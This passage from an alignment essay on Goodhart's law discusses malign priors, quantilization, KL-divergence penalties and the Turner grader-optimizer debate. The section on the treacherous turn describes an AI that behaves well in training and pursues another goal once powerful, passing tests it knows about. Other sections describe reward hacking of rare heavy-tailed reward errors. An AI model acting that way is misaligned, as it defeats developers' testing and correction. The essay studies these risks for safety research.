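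Kosoy replied that limited influence may be enough, because the agent could use it all on one irreversible catastrophe. Until then, its hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights. A similar dispute took place in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One commenter pointed out that the learner's total error can exceed that of any efficient predictor by at most the predictor's length in bits. Another answered that a hypothesis with goals can wait indefinitely before making its false prediction. The arithmetic supports the second commenter. Giving a true outcome a probability of one in 1,000 adds about 10 bits of error, so if the predictor is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows about 100 such errors.

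Learning values is harder still, because nobody observes values directly. Kosoy imagines a hypothesis in which the user's life is a sort of *Truman Show*. The user's real values are completely alien, and the user only pretends to be human because of the circumstances of the simulation. This hypothesis can predict everything the user does, so no observation counts against it. The natural latent theorems don't exclude it either. If it makes the same predictions as the ordinary hypothesis, it must also contain the ordinary human concept, but under it the user really wants something else.

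One defence is for the AI to ask whenever its hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator, deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and asks for more data with the remaining probability. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the demonstrator would do A and a 10% chance of B, while another gives 20% and 80%. A learner that used the lower figure for each action would do A 20% of the time, do B 10% of the time and ask for more data the other 70%. No single hypothesis could then make it do something that was very unlikely under the others.

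This works only if the true hypothesis has enough weight for the learner to consult it. If malign hypotheses are 30 bits ahead, the true one has about a billionth of the total weight, and a learner that consulted every hypothesis with at least that much weight would ask for help almost constantly. Asking also doesn't expose the *Truman Show* hypothesis, which predicts the same answers as the ordinary one.

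Natural abstractions therefore don't remove malign hypotheses, though it is unclear how much those hypotheses matter. One participant in the debate accepted the argument in theory but thought it was unlikely to be important in realistic cases, because a learner that relied on hypotheses much smarter than itself would be using its computing power poorly.

### An AI that behaves well until it no longer has to

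Garrabrant also counts the *treacherous turn*, where an AI behaves well while it is weak and then pursues its own goal once it is strong enough, as adversarial Goodhart. The developers' target is an AI that does what people want forever, but they select using a proxy, which is whether it does so in training, where it doesn't have enough power to take over. W is whatever the AI wants to do with the universe.

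*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) explains that such an AI would have a reason to behave well only if it expects the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training will stop or because of something the AI does. The expectation doesn't have to be correct. An AI might reach it by reasoning about how it was made, or by giving some probability to the pressure not lasting indefinitely.

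Selecting for good behaviour can't separate this AI from one that pursues what people want. Suppose that 1% of the AIs that developers could produce pursue human values, another 1% pursue something else but behave well in training, and the rest behave badly. Perfect testing would remove the last group but leave equal numbers of the other two, however long it went on. If AIs understood human values better, more of them might be able to imitate good behaviour. If 5% could do this and still only 1% pursued human values, five out of six of the AIs that passed would be imitators.

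Natural abstractions may make an AI less likely to pursue a rough approximation of what its developers intended, such as schmonesty instead of honesty. When Wentworth made this point, another participant in the discussion replied that they don't help against deception, because a deceptive AI also learns the correct concept but uses it only to understand the world. The participant thought they might even be a reason to *expect* deception, because if the concept first appears in the AI's model of the world, one of the simplest ways for the AI to use it is to have some other goal and consult the concept to look good.

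Having the concept is therefore no protection unless the AI also pursues it. If it does, W is the same as V, so the AI has nothing to gain by waiting and is no longer this kind of adversary.

### How adversaries use extreme states

An adversary can manipulate a few states with extreme proxy scores more easily than every state. Suppose an AI picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 ordinary plans, and one ordinary plan in a million is bad but would get the top score. The AI has about a 1% chance of picking such a plan. An adversary who can add one bad plan with an inflated score can make the AI pick it every time. How rare that plan was under the reference distribution doesn't matter, so a concept that is right about almost all ordinary plans offers little protection.

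Selecting less aggressively helps if the adversary's resources are limited. An AI that picks at random from the top 10% of the 10,000 plans would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the planted one. To be sure of success, the adversary would have to plant all 1,000 of the top plans.

Adversaries don't always need extreme states, though. A forger wants a payslip that looks like every other payslip, so penalising unfamiliar states, which can help with extremal Goodhart, would do little to stop him. Corrections also last longer when nobody is trying to get around them. If an AI overrates long answers, its developers can retrain it on long answers, and nobody will respond by looking for another error to exploit. In Go, by contrast, new attackers kept finding ways to beat the retrained programs.

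The difference is greatest when the adversary is the AI itself. An AI with a slightly wrong concept might pass thousands of tests, but it would fail one that happened to cover a case where the concept was wrong. An AI that was only pretending to share human values could pass that test too, if it knew it was being tested.

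## Whether an AI must search out the states where its concept fails

An adversary looks for the states where a concept fails because it can gain from them. In the extremal argument, the AI does much the same to its own concept by choosing whichever state scores highest. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disagrees that an AI would choose this way. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), he argues that an AI that cares about diamonds has no reason to look for plans that exploit errors in its own concept of a diamond. If he is right, that concept doesn't have to be flawless.

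### Caring about diamonds and caring about the score

Turner imagines a mother whose child has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. If he cares about her evaluation, his ideal plan is the one she would rate highest. As he gets smarter, he will find plans that impress her without involving any work, and she can prevent this only if her evaluations are right for every plan he could think of. A child who cares about the work itself drops a plan if he expects it to lead to less work.

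Both children evaluate plans, but they want different things. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is only using his evaluation to choose. If his sole goal were to carry out the plan he would rate as most fun, he would welcome a plan that tricked him into a high rating. Turner calls an agent with that kind of goal a grader-optimizer.

An AI that can predict its own thinking could also avoid plans that would deceive it. Suppose that examining a plan in detail would manipulate the AI into rating it extremely highly. The AI must first decide whether to examine the plan, and if it predicts that doing so would leave it fooled and with fewer diamonds, it will think about something else. Turner accepts that the optimizer's curse still applies, but expects it to be mild. For example, if he is grumpy while considering one of three research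 projects, he may pass over the best one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

He also doubts that values are the kind of thing anyone can maximise. On his account, a liking for candy consists of thousands of small learned influences on decisions, such as reaching for candy when it is in view. A person who lost one of these would still like candy. A search for whatever most strongly activates these influences would probably find something bizarre rather than a life with plenty of candy. Turner is confident that his own brain contains no exact formulation of human values that could withstand any amount of optimisation, though some researchers hope for one.

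This would help natural abstractions, because a match in typical cases might then be enough. But Turner's argument mainly concerns errors that the AI would count as errors. One commenter pointed out that an AI can only want diamonds *as the AI understands them*. Where its understanding differs from its developers', they will think it is exploiting a loophole, while the AI will think it has found a clever way to make a lot of diamonds. An AI like Turner's would reject a plan that merely made it believe it had diamonds. But if its concept of a diamond covers only being hard, shiny and dense, it would have no reason to reject fakes with those properties.

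Turner replies that having different values is not the same as searching for the differences. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't looking for drinks that Turner would think overrated. That is true, but the extremal argument only requires some disagreements to be among the states the AI likes best, even if the AI never looks for them. Turner agrees that an AI that wanted paperclips would make plans that were systematically bad for people. An AI whose concept was nearly right might do much better, depending on how hard it selected and how fragile human values are.

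Another commenter thought the real difficulty was vagueness, and said this probably came down to doubts about the natural abstraction hypothesis. An AI trained to value humans might decide, without fooling itself, to keep them alive but comatose, or to kill them and preserve their history.

### Whether planning already searches for high scores

Turner sketched a program for an AI of the kind he has in mind. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and adopts the first one that raises the number of diamonds it predicts. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. A critic objected that this program searches for plans that score highly on a diamond evaluation, which is what Turner had warned against.

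Turner answered with a comparison to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Gradient descent reduces a network's errors step by step, but it behaves quite differently from a process that picks at random among the best possible networks. He also expects an AI's training to affect which plans it thinks of. An AI that learned by acquiring diamonds would tend to think of better ways to make them, while one that learned by getting high ratings from a diamond evaluator would tend to think of ways to study the evaluator. He admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of the difference. The critic replied that both designs depend on some part of the AI noticing when a plan would trick it, so the dispute is about how often that part would fail.

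Searching step by step can also amount to strong selection. Suppose a plan has six independent parts, its score is the sum of the scores of the parts, and the AI picks the best of five options for each. It compares only 30 options but ends up with the highest-scoring of 15,625 possible plans. An AI could therefore reach states that ordinary behaviour almost never produces, even if it never considered most of the possible plans.

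A different critic expects capable minds to turn their values into explicit goals. If the hardworking child moved to a tropical island with recorded lessons, a grandmother who bakes cakes and nobody to discipline him, the habits he formed at school would be little use. But he could notice what the habits were for, adopt hard work as a goal, and plan around the new distractions. The critic thinks Goodhart's law returns at this point, because the explicit goal may differ from the habits it summarises. In the critic's example, a kind person might combine several kindly impulses into utilitarianism and then do harm in its name.

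Another participant doubted that many people do this, since their existing values hold them back. The critic agreed about most people but expected superintelligent AIs to take their own conclusions more seriously. Human examples can't settle how such AIs would behave, because they show only what minds with human abilities tend to do.

Training may search for high scores even if the AI itself doesn't. Turner suggests starting with a pretrained model and rewarding it whenever it collects diamonds. If the person giving the rewards sometimes mistakes glass for diamond, training will strengthen whatever led the model to the glass. Similarly, reinforcement learning changed Gao and colleagues' language models towards whatever the reward model scored highly, and this didn't require the language models to seek a high score.

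FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about "helper" models, which assist in training or overseeing a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper's output is the training signal. It is less likely to do so if it is optimised for a goal largely independent of the helper, for instance when the helper only inspects it for signs of a hidden goal. A concept that an AI uses safely in its own decisions could therefore fail if developers used it as a reward for training another AI.

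### How much selection a typical-case match can support

Some selection seems unavoidable, so it matters how much an imperfect concept can withstand before it fails. Jessica Taylor designed quantilization with this in mind while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

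A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary actions, which makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. Its chance of landing in a disagreement set of ordinary probability d is therefore at most d/q. This bound suits a typical-case match because it depends only on the total probability of the disagreements, not on where they are or how highly the AI would score them.

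*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Jeremy Gillen, 2023) extends the bound to any method that makes some ordinary actions more likely and others less likely. If no action's harm can be negative, the method multiplies the average harm by at most the largest factor by which it raises any action's probability.

An AI that selects less hard gets less of the target. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution and are exactly right. An AI that picks from the top 10% gets an average value of 1.76, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%. Picking the best of 10,000 would give about 3.85.

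The loss is much worse for tasks that ordinary behaviour almost never accomplishes, because the bound applies to good actions too. If one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking one. To find such a plan reliably, it would need a q of about one in a million, and it would then have no guarantee against equally rare disagreements. Quantilization works well when good plans are much more common than bad ones that look good. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, goes too far in calling the chance of something extreme minuscule, because that depends on how d compares with q.

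The risk also grows with the number of choices. If each choice has an independent 1% chance of landing in the disagreement set, 100 choices have a 63% chance of including at least one disagreement. The problem is greater if the choices are steps in a single plan. An AI that picks each of six steps from the top 10% can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as it was, even though each step looks fairly ordinary. Gillen proposes that the AI take the earlier steps into account when choosing each new one, so that the limit applies to the whole plan. One commenter doubted that plans can often be divided in a way that allows this.

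Turner and his co-author Garrett Baker had asked what the starting distribution should be and how anyone would set q. Gillen answers that an AI could start by imitating people, and that developers should set q according to how reliable the AI's concept is, which they can estimate by testing it on ordinary cases that they didn't use in training. If 3,000 random cases turn up no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that d is below about 0.001, and a q of 0.1 then keeps the risk for each choice below about 1%. To keep the same limit with a q of 0.001, they would need about 300,000 cases without a disagreement.

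Developers without test cases could use theoretical bounds instead, but these can be very loose. Gillen mentions one that puts a digit classifier's error rate at no more than about 16%, when the true rate is nearer 1.8%. An AI relying on a 16% bound would have no guarantee even when picking from the top 16% of options, since all of those could be errors.

Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best policy if all one knows is a limit on the average error of the scores. Suppose the scores range evenly from 0 to 1 and differ from the true values by at most 0.005 on average. Picking at random from the top 10% gives an average score of 0.95, and errors can make the average true value at most 0.05 lower. The AI is therefore guaranteed an average true value of at least 0.90, which is the best guarantee available. Picking from the top 1% guarantees only 0.495, because errors could then lower the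 average by as much as 0.5. Choosing at random from all ordinary actions gives the same guarantee.

### Penalties for moving away from ordinary behaviour

Developers of language models often use another limit. They train a model to maximise the score from a reward model minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its behaviour and the original model's. This should keep its output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

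Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any nonzero limit on divergence, some model meets both while producing text hardly better than before. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces text whose score is far too high.

Suppose the error exceeds any level t above 1 with probability 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million texts. A model that produces them once in 1,000 texts raises its average score by about 20 while diverging from the original model by only about 0.01 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 texts, the average score rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. With standard normal errors, a divergence of 0.01 nats could raise the average error by only about 0.14.

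Light tails give a much better result. If the target and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, the expected value of the target grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. This assumes that training finds the best model at each penalty strength.

The heavy-tailed theorem doesn't show that training will find the bad models. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty the score and the divergence will probably both keep growing, which might still let the target improve. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed level. Once rare hacks produce very large rewards, a model can gain more reward by making them more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. Developers could cap the reward, but that can distort the goal. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would get the same reward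 for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Quantilization is safer against rare, enormous errors because it limits how much more likely any action can become, whereas KL divergence limits only an average. In the example above, the model made an event 100,000 times as likely while barely increasing the divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have made it at most ten times as likely, or once in 10 million texts. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed penalising changes in which states a system reaches, and not just changes in its actions. That may catch more of what matters, but Kwa and colleagues show that KL divergence has the same weakness when applied to states.

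Their measurements suggest that the reward models they tested don't have this problem. The language model would almost never write the highest-scoring text that their search found for Starling 7B-alpha. Producing it 1% of the time would have taken a divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, so a better search might find something worse.

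If errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that texts with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the ones Kwa and colleagues examined. If errors do depend on quality, developers would have to worry about hard selection even after confirming that a reward model had light tails.

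### A larger target, and caution about the unfamiliar

The title of Gillen's essay refers to the range of value concepts that would be good enough. Suppose the plans that the AI's concept is wrong about always get the top scores, and developers will accept a 1% chance that the AI picks one. If the AI takes the best of a million ordinary plans, its concept can be wrong about at most one plan in 100 million. If it picks at random from the top 10%, the concept can be wrong about one in 1,000. Training is much more likely to produce a concept that meets the looser standard, and natural abstractions wouldn't have to be nearly as exact.

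Gillen adds that developers could leave most of human values out. An AI that has to run one experiment needs to know what it means for the experiment to go well, and can be uncertain about the value of everything else. He thinks uncertainty should be easier to generalise than values, because the AI can follow a rule as simple as being less sure of a state the further it is from the training data.

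In his formal version, the AI considers every way of assigning value that fits what its developers know about its reliability, and chooses the mix of plans that does best in the worst case. It sometimes avoids the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too noisy, which an ordinary quantilizer never does. The AI's uncertainty also stays fixed while it operates. This prevents a failure that one commenter had worried about, in which an AI treats true human values as a fact it can discover, becomes certain that it has found them, and then optimises without restraint. However, it also stops the AI from learning more about what people want.

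Gillen describes his approach as a solution to Goodhart's law, but accepts that it would still favour overrated plans a little. His best guess for how to stop a quantilizer from building a successor that maximises is to penalise plans that would give the AI much more power than its developers expect it to have.

Avoiding unfamiliar states helps only if the AI recognises which states are unfamiliar. Suppose it judges familiarity by a concept of diamond that covers only hardness, shine and density. A fake diamond that matches a real one on all three would give it no reason for caution, because the concept leaves out the structure that makes the fake unusual. If the AI compared objects atom by atom instead, everything it made would be unfamiliar and it could hardly act. Its developers would want it to notice the differences that people care about, but an AI that could reliably do that would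 already know much of what its concept of value was missing.
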